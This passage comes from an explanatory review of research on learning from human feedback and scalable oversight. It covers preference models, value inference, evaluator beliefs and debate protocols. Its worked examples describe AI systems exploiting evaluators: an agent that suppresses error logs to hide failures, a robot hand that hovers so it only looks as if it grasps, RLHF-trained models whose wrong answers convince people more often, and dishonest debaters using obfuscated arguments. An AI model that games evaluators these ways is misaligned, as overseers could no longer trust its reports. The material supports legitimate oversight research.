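One of the paper's examples involves a car and a brick wall. Suppose the driver loses 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape. In one clip, a car that was safe speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends when a crash has become unavoidable. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves and escapes with a scrape. The rewards add up to 0 in the first clip and −5 in the second, so a model based on sums ranks the first higher. But the first driver has turned a situation worth 0 into one worth −100, a regret of 100, while the second has got the best result still possible, a regret of 0. A model based on regret therefore ranks the second clip higher, as most people presumably would.

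Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a simulated grid world. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and led to policies that better matched what people wanted. The researchers also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the original, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes aren't.

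The models make largely the same predictions about two complete answers to the same prompt, because nothing comes afterwards, but their predictions can differ for unfinished work, such as a single argument in an essay. Yan and Lipton's evaluators add up points for the argument and for reaching its goal. Real evaluators might also consider whether the argument leaves the essay in a good position to continue. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best available action, which is less likely in tasks that require more expertise than they have. Like the other models here, it also assumes that people know what the system did.

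When people don't follow the assumed model, developers can try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this that aim to leave people's values unchanged. Showing evaluators the total reward or regret of each clip brought their choices close to the intended model. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating those numbers requires already knowing the reward. Training people to apply one of the models also worked well. Rewording the question worked only for some models in some settings.

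In a follow-up, trained evaluators had to apply what they had learned to a new task. Their choices there showed no sign of following one of the models, and the researchers suspect this was because the process was too tiring. Yan and Lipton assume that evaluators can follow an instruction to put an extremely high weight on reaching the goal. People may be able to learn such a rule for one task, but given this result, a developer can't assume they will keep to it in the next.

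### A human model from prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, such as their current wealth, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *KTO*. The method uses a label of good or bad for each output, so it doesn't need comparisons between outputs.

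The method trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. For each output y, it calculates

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

where π(y) is how often the current policy writes y. An output that has become twice as common as it was in the starting model has a value of 0.69. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes the reference point as an average, over many prompts, of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Training then tries to make good outputs count as gains from this point and bad ones as losses, and the two kinds can have different weights.

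Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed methods based on comparisons. They suggest that successful training methods work partly because they reflect human biases, but conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. The results don't prove that evaluators follow prospect theory when they read chatbot answers, since KTO has other practical advantages that might explain its performance. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) notes that KTO copes well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

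KTO trains the policy on an objective that includes people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. Horter and colleagues list the same sensitivity among the biases that can distort people's choices. Evidence that people have this sensitivity doesn't settle whether training should include it in the objective or treat it as a bias.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can settle it. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which is the process that turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose an evaluator always picks the more confident of two answers. This could be because:

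- they value accuracy, but a confident tone fools them;
- they value a confident tone and choose perfectly;
- they dislike a confident tone and always choose the opposite of what they want;
- they don't care either way, and pick confident answers out of habit.

All four explanations predict the same choices, so more comparisons wouldn't show which one is right. Even the Bradley–Terry formula has this problem. If β and all the qualities change sign, the product $\beta(q_A - q_B)$ stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. Researchers rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive, which comparisons alone can't test.

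It would be convenient if the sensible explanation were also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. The last three explanations can be very short, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. The sensible one also has to specify how strongly a confident tone fools this person, and on which topics. Reversing both the values and the planner hardly changes the length, so simplicity doesn't even favour a person's values over their exact opposites. (The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.)

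Looking inside someone's reasoning could help show what they value. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. Someone could tell which is true from the steps of her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step meant. Asking people about their values isn't a complete solution either, because their answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

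People regularly infer each other's values and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which observation alone can't provide. Any method for correcting evaluators needs such assumptions too. Horter and colleagues take some of these assumptions from probability theory, which shows that the usual answer to the Linda problem is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues know the right answers during calibration because they chose the goal.

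A bias can do much less harm when developers have this kind of outside knowledge. The evaluators in the earlier example overrate a confident tone by 1.5, so a standard reward model scores the better, plainly written output 0.5 below the confident one. A developer who knows the size of the bias can subtract 1.5 from the confident output's score, which puts the plain output ahead by the true gap of 1.

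Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some departures from rationality can improve an algorithm's inferences about what a person wants, if the algorithm knows what kind of departures they are. For example, if it knows how an evaluator's errors depend on the gap in quality between two outputs, it can estimate that gap from how often the evaluator picks the worse one. It couldn't do this with an evaluator who never errs, because they would pick the better output whether it was slightly better or much better.

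In the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the differences between one irrationality and another. In one example, a simulated person could see at most four steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward and missed a better one further away. An algorithm that assumed ordinary noisy choices would infer that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

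### How much a small modelling error matters

No model of a human will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in the worst case, even a tiny error in the model can lead an algorithm to infer almost completely wrong values from demonstrations.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm must infer whether they value high or low numbers. They pick 1, so the algorithm concludes that they value high numbers. But suppose people who value low numbers have a quirk that makes them greatly overrate a tiny range around 1. The choice of 1 is then strong evidence that the person values low numbers. A model that omits this quirk is wrong only about that tiny range, but the single observation falls inside it.

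Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data are. They also give a condition that rules it out. Roughly, each action must point to a single best estimate of the person's values, and must become steadily less likely as the assumed values move away from that estimate. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in values} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the human model}$$

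where c is larger when the probability falls off more sharply. Halving the error in the human model halves this limit, though the actual error in the inferred values may not fall in step.

The condition can fail in simple cases, although it seems natural. Coming to like chocolate even more won't make someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla. In one small navigation task, however, moving up is the best choice when an unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

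The researchers tested the relationship with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the pad's location from their play. Its estimate improved as the researchers shifted the assumed human model from near-perfect play towards the way people really played, and small modelling errors never led to terrible estimates.

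This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number. A reward model for essays has to learn far more, and a policy then trains against the remaining errors. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred values, but not the damage it causes after this further training, and they acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors.

### Information that feedback leaves out

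Even a perfect human model can't recover information that the feedback doesn't contain. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel between the truth and the trained model. If the model learns about the truth only through this channel, then by a standard result in information theory

$$I(\text{truth};\ \text{model}) \le I(\text{truth};\ \text{feedback})$$

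where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose evaluators can't tell which of two proofs contains a mistake, so they give the same feedback either way. If the first proof is the correct one 70% of the time, the best a model can do is always choose it, and be wrong 30% of the time. More feedback of the same kind won't reduce this error, and neither will a larger model.

The paper's main theorem is less informative than it sounds. According to the theorem, systems trained mainly on human feedback have a minimum error above zero. But this minimum error is the gap between the policies that do best according to the feedback and the truly best policy, and the theorem assumes that this gap is positive. The informative cases are those like the two proofs, where it is clear what the feedback leaves out.

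The experiments add little support. On school mathematics problems, scores based on human feedback alone identified the correct solution in 69.6% of pairs. This rose to 100% when an outside signal replaced the human feedback, but that signal was whether the solution matched the known answer, so perfect accuracy was guaranteed. In tests on real preference data, every reward model scored below 50% on a choice between two options, with or without an outside signal.

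Still, the argument is useful for thinking about AI assistants. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that signals generated by a model can reduce noise but don't add fundamentally new information about the truth, whereas running code or looking something up can. This is consistent with the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, where search results and quotations helped people more than the AI's reasoning and verdict did. Decomposition can also increase the information in the feedback. When evaluators report how many drivers would stop coming according to each argument, they reveal a contradiction that their verdicts on each argument would have left out.

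### The charge of paternalism

Giving a choice a low β amounts to deciding that the evaluator didn't mean it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

This is a good defence for the Linda problem, because anyone can check that feminist bank tellers are all bank tellers. It is weaker when there is no right answer to check against. An evaluator who prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one about a serious illness might be avoiding bad news, or might think a frightened patient needs kindness. Even researchers' standards of rationality can be controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in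 a well-known puzzle about gambles.

Without correction, training with a fixed β treats whatever evaluators usually pick as better, including confident answers that are wrong. But correction can go much further than adjusting β. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system trying to serve an irrational person's values as well as possible would have a reason to take decisions away from that person.

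Developers could instead tell evaluators about a suspected bias and let them choose again. The evaluators would still make the decision, but the explanation may influence them. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds.

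## Modelling what evaluators see and believe

Evaluators can judge sensibly and still give misleading feedback if they are wrong about what the system did. In the simulated robot hand example described earlier, evaluators approved because they thought they saw the hand grasp a ball. What the system learns from their approval depends on whether that approval is attributed to what the hand did or to what the evaluators thought it did.

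Suppose a real grasp is worth 2 and a miss is worth 0. Hovering in front of the ball is a miss, but it looks the same on video as a grasp. Evaluators who see either one think there is a 90% chance the hand is holding the ball, so they value the clip at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, they choose it over a clip of an obvious miss 86% of the time.

Standard preference learning attributes the evaluator's feedback to the actual behaviour. A reward model that receives the true positions of the hand and the ball learns to score both hovering and grasping at 1.8. If the hand can always hover but succeeds in only 60% of its attempts to grasp, hovering earns 1.8 on average and trying to grasp earns 1.08, so the policy learns to hover even though hovering is worth nothing.

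Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the behaviour that evaluators believed they were seeing. The score of 1.8 for hovering reflected their belief that there was a 90% chance of a grasp and a 10% chance of a miss. Obvious misses score 0, so a grasp must be worth 1.8/0.9, or 2. Hovering now scores 0 and trying to grasp scores 1.2, so the policy learns to grasp. Both calculations use the same choices by the evaluators.

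This only works if developers know what the evaluators believed. The researchers who trained the hand instead added thick white lines to the video as visual cues, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. Showing evaluators more, when developers can, is usually the simpler remedy.

### How a partial view rewards appearances

Partial observability means that evaluators see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that an evaluator who sees observations o considers every course of events s that could have produced them, gives each a probability B(s | o), and judges by the expected quality

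$$\hat{q}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, q(s)$$

The evaluator's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with this apparent quality in place of true quality. If comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine observations, standard training favours the policy with the highest average apparent quality.

Evaluators who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences could give correct feedback without observing anything. For other evaluators, apparent quality can differ from true quality, and Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can exploit the difference.

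A policy shows deceptive inflation when evaluators overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's, and it looks better to them than the best policy does. It shows overjustification when it reduces how much evaluators underestimate it, but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

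They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever standard training settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, while the best one looks worse to evaluators. The core of the argument is short. On average,

$$\text{apparent quality} = \text{true quality} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

The trained policy appears better than the best policy but is actually worse. So evaluators must overestimate its quality more than they do the best policy's (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

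Their example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a second package. Evaluators see only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. The second installation adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. Suppose it succeeds half the time, and evaluators consider a hidden failure 1 point worse than an open one.

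With normal logging, the agent gets 11 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of 3.5. Suppressing errors lowers the true average to 3, but after a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). They then value this log at −2, so suppressing errors appears to average 4.5, and training favours it. Normal logging would look better only if evaluators were more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

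In the example of overjustification, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, in which case it produces a long log that evaluators dislike. Suppose the first package is worth 1, and the second has even odds of success, adding 5 if it succeeds and subtracting 1 if it fails. The long log subtracts 1. Installing the second package quietly then gives an average total of 3, and installing it with detailed logging gives 2.5. But if evaluators think there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, the quiet installation appears to be worth 0.75, so the agent learns to produce the long log to prove that it did the work.

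Standard training never leads the agent to choose the quiet installation, however likely evaluators think it is that silence means success. Stopping early produces the same log as a quiet success and never risks a visible failure. For example, if evaluators think silence means success 90% of the time, the agent does best by skipping the second installation and getting credit for it anyway.

### Evidence from people with limited time

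The evaluators in these examples are formulas, but Wen and colleagues tested people on two tasks. The first was the question-answering task described earlier, with three minutes per question. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write tests for it. The table shows how often people misjudged outputs before and after RLHF, and how often they accepted outputs that were wrong.

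| Task and training reward | Misjudged, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. The question-answering results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF because of faults that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the training. The programming task had no passages to cut short, so those particular faults can't have affected it.

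The programming experiment is limited in a different way, because its reward didn't come from human feedback. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This stand-in agreed with people's verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

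Test results show only part of how a program behaves. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people had to rely more on their tests.

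Carelessness doesn't explain the result. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten evaluators, but with so small a sample the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049). When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the partial reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

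### Recovering values from mistaken beliefs

If developers know what evaluators believe, they can look for values that, combined with those beliefs, explain the feedback, as in the calculation for the robot hand. More than one set of values may fit. In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can infer only an average of the values evaluators place on the two kinds of success. A reward that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed fits the feedback equally well if it undervalues ordinary success by enough to keep that average the same.

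Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated evaluators in four versions of the software examples. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that allowed for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. It failed in the case worked through above, where evaluators who saw only the message about the drivers thought the agent was equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure. The agent still suppressed errors in that case, even though training used a correct model of the evaluators' beliefs. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback there was ambiguous too. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

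People don't really assign probabilities to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that they think in terms of features, such as how scary a story is. If $v_i$ is how much the evaluator values feature i, $\lambda_i$ is how much of it an output really has, and $\epsilon_i$ is how much the evaluator believes it has, then

$$\text{true quality} = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_i \epsilon_i v_i$$

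The values are the same in both sums, so feedback on misunderstood outputs can still reveal them. In one of the paper's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories, and developers know how much of each feature she sees in each one.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
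| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 involve only plot and moral lessons, and their ratings fit only if a non-linear plot is worth 2 and a moral lesson −1. It then follows from story 1's rating that rule-breaking is worth −2, and from story 3's that scariness is worth 1. Developers can now score any story whose features they know. If they had known in advance that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, they would not have needed story 3.

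More generally, developers can recover true quality exactly if the real features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw in the outputs they rated. In Lang and Forré's example of how this can fail, an evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability in a program. The evaluator values working code at 2 and a vulnerability at −10, so they rate the flawed program 2. If they notice no vulnerabilities in the other programs either, their ratings are consistent with any value for a vulnerability, including +10, which would train a policy to write vulnerable code.

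Adding a similar program in which the evaluator notices the vulnerability solves this. The evaluator rates it −8, which shows that a noticed vulnerability lowers the rating by 10, so developers can lower the first program's score to −8 as well. A reward model that attributed both ratings to the actual code would score each program at −3, because the two have the same features.

Evaluators don't need to catch every flaw, as long as they sometimes catch each kind and developers know when they did. The second condition is harder to meet. Developers who know that an evaluator missed a vulnerability could often just point it out, so the method is more useful when the knowledge is inside an AI model, in a form that nobody can easily extract and show to the evaluator.

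### Covering an unknown belief model

Developers don't have a list of the features an evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré therefore replace the requirement of an exact belief model with a weaker one, which they call covering. A belief model covers the evaluator's real one if, for any values the evaluator might hold, it can reproduce both the resulting true qualities and the resulting feedback. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the qualities developers infer with it are correct, even if its features differ from the evaluator's.

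In the worked example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid that contains a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't see how high the hand and the button are. The evaluator cares only about where the hand is relative to the button when it presses. Developers can list every arrangement of hand and button separately, as long as they require rotated and mirrored arrangements to have the same value. This model covers the evaluator's model and leaves no ambiguity.

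Without the requirement, a reward could add 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image. The evaluator can't tell the two arrangements apart, so the amounts cancel out in the evaluator's expectations and the feedback doesn't change. So although a more flexible model is more likely to cover the real one, it can also leave more ambiguity.

For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as the features. Their proposal works as follows:

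1. One model reads what the evaluator saw. Ideally, its internal activations represent what the evaluator believed, including their misunderstandings.
2. Developers fit a set of weights that predicts the evaluator's feedback from these activations.
3. A second, highly capable model reads everything the system did. Developers apply the same weights to its activations to score the true behaviour.

When evaluators only lack information, the same model can do both jobs. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only what the evaluators could see. When evaluators have the information but can't understand it, the first model has to reproduce their misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a copy saved earlier in training, when it was less capable.

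The proposal depends on human concepts corresponding to simple weighted sums of a model's activations. Work on sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into features people can interpret, gives this some support. But Lang and Forré call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part and report no experiments on it. A model can give a false answer while its activations still indicate the true one, so a prompt might change what it writes without changing how it represents the facts. An earlier copy of the model might have different blind spots from the evaluator's.

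The capable model also has to represent the flaws that people miss. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from their trained model's activations, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar technique had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' model had only 7 billion parameters and may not have represented the errors at all, but the result is a reason to test the proposal on ordinary mistakes as well as planted ones.

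### Beliefs about what the system can do

Even an evaluator who sees everything in a clip has to guess what the system would do next. This problem came up earlier with plans, which evaluators judged either as the system would currently execute them or as if it executed every part perfectly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem for single actions. In its opening example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but can be fatal for one who makes mistakes.

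The regret model from the previous section assumes that evaluators compare each action with the best one available, and so imagine perfect behaviour afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with the policy b that the evaluator imagines the trained system will follow. Leaving out discounting of later rewards, the evaluator scores a clip by

$$\sum_t \big( Q_b(s_t, a_t) - V_b(s_t) \big)$$

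Here $V_b(s)$ is the total reward that the imagined policy would collect from situation $s$, and $Q_b(s, a)$ is what it would collect if it took action $a$ first.

In their simplest case, a safe action leads to a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a further choice between +10 and −10. An evaluator who expects the system to choose correctly values the risky action at 10. If the trained system will choose wrongly 60% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, and the evaluator should have preferred the safe one. If it will choose wrongly only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth 4, and a more pessimistic evaluator would be wrong to reject it.

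Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads evaluators to make the choices that produce the best trained policy. With unlimited error-free comparisons and a system that can learn any behaviour, the ideal is to assume the system will act perfectly. Otherwise, it depends on what the system can realistically achieve, which may be unknown before training. They also bound how much a wrong belief can harm the trained policy. If the evaluator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by at most δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 times δ, and the proof covers only one-step clips and error-free choices. The bound is therefore more useful for showing that small misjudgements have limited effects than for predicting how large those effects will be.

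They tested the idea in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the system sometimes took random actions. Simulated evaluators assumed various rates of random actions, which could differ from the actual rate. The table shows the average return of the trained policy.

| Rate assumed by evaluator | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
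| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. Wrongly assuming perfection lost only 0.4 points when the system acted randomly 30% of the time and 1.1 points at 50%, while underestimating a perfect system lost more than 4. In this grid, at least, assuming perfection was a reasonable default for an evaluator who didn't know how often the system acted randomly.

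Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about ability affect people's choices. Participants compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups.

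People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The short crash video may have shifted preferences by making people think about danger, without changing what they expected this car to do. The study didn't test whether the shifted preferences would train a better driver.

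The researchers suggest that developers tell evaluators about a system's known limitations, or collect comparisons in rounds and show evaluators the latest policy's behaviour before each round. The second suggestion would also help people who judge plans, because they could see how well the system currently executes them. But it works only if evaluators can see the failures, because showing them more logs from an agent that suppresses its errors would make them trust it more.

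## How human errors pass through a hierarchy

A hierarchy combines many small judgements into one large one, so small error rates can add up to a large one. Suppose a question splits into three, each of those into three more, and each of those into three again, which makes 27 leaf questions. An evaluator answers each leaf question correctly 98% of the time, and the answer at the top is right only if all 27 leaf answers are. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

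$$0.98^{27} \approx 0.58$$

An evaluator who almost never errs on a leaf question therefore gets the main question wrong 42% of the time. Larger trees require much lower error rates. With 15,625 leaves, as in the earlier example of iterated amplification, a 90% chance of answering the main question correctly would require an error rate of about one in 148,000 on leaf questions.

Voting helps a great deal if evaluators err independently. A majority of three is wrong on a leaf only when at least two evaluators are wrong, which happens about 0.12% of the time. With that error rate, the answer at the top is right about 97% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which all evaluators share half of their errors.

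| Evaluators per leaf | Main question answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 58% |
| Three, independent errors | 97% |
| Three, half of the errors shared | 76% |
| Three, all errors shared | 58% |

In the half-shared case, a thousand evaluators per leaf would still leave the result at about 76%.

The rule for combining answers matters as much as the error rate. In Yan and Lipton's two-level system, losses are added together, so a badly judged argument affects only that argument's points. A tree can also be built with redundancy, so that each claim needs only two of the three claims below it. Independent errors of 2% at the leaves then shrink to 0.12% one layer up and 0.0004% at the next. But eight wrong leaf answers in the right places still overturn the conclusion, and a bias that affects one kind of question could easily cause eight.

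### Checking one path through the tree

In a debate, an evaluator needs to settle only one leaf question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game judged by a person. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the person decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

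"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists all the advantages of the two places. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, a single line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as one game between two professional Go players is evidence about which is stronger.

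Counting primes gives a more exact example of the mechanism. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice claims there are 78,500, Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks the same question about that half. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The debate exposes an error in a count over a million numbers, and the evaluator only has to check some additions and that one number.

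Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly, an evaluator limited to quick checks can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call the result an analogy because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. For real systems, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

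Their own experiment involved no people. A neural network judged which handwritten digit an image showed after seeing only six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and to 74.4% if it could change its digit later. With random pixels, the network's errors were scattered across many digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, where the liar had found weaknesses in the network.

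An evaluator who is wrong on 2% of leaf questions and sees only one of the 27 would give the wrong verdict 2% of the time if that question were chosen at random, but the debaters choose it. Suppose Alice's argument is entirely correct, and Bob knows which questions this evaluator gets wrong. Bob can win whenever at least one of the 27 is among them, which happens 42% of the time. Debate removes most of the harm from random errors, but debaters can steer towards errors they can predict.

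Irving and colleagues discuss a version of this problem called belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several evaluators, giving more weight to better evaluators, training people to judge, or finding out which questions people can't judge confidently. The majority vote is the least promising of these against belief bias, because people often share the beliefs in question.

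### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people played both debaters and evaluators, mostly arguing about physics problems. One of several problems the researchers fixed was that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination. A copy of an AI debater is saved when it makes a statement, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it can't adapt its answer.

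They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know contain an error neither can locate. One example involves a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and splitting the range further doesn't help.

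Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because an evaluator could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound natural and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, a debater defending a wrong answer will have made several useful false claims without knowing which ones are false.

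An honest argument can look the same to an evaluator as a dishonest one. Both may be long and may collapse if one step fails, with one debater saying that each step is very probably right and the other saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees for honest arguments, each with around 30 claims even though less than half of the tree had been written out. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was whether a claim was nearly 100% or 96% certain. To side with the honest debater, an evaluator often needed to be at least 99% confident, which isn't possible with a 2% error rate. Barnes and Christiano considered that level of confidence unreasonable to expect.

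If only one leaf is flawed, choosing a leaf at random would find it about 4% of the time among 27 leaves and almost never among 15,625. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can reliably check only arguments that are small enough to search this way, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Prover-estimator debate

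Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the statement in question is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
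3. Bob estimates probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it until they reach a leaf, which a person judges.

Alice earns a starting reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. In each later round, apart from a scaling factor, she gets

$$\pm(\text{outcome} - \text{Bob's estimate})$$

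with a plus sign if she said the estimate was too low and a minus sign if she said it was too high. At the leaf, the outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own estimates for the subclaims, so Alice profits if those contradict his estimate for the claim above them and she predicted the direction. Bob loses whatever she gains.

If exactly one leaf claim in the earlier tree of 27 leaves is false and neither debater knows which, Bob still knows that the argument as a whole fails, so he gives the main claim a probability near zero. He gives each of the three subclaims a 1/3 chance of being false, each claim below the chosen one 1/9, and each leaf 1/27. These estimates are consistent. If Alice says that her chosen leaf is more likely to be true than Bob estimates, she gains 1/27 in 26 cases out of 27 and loses 26/27 in the other,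 for an average of zero. She can beat Bob only by knowing more about the flaw than he does.

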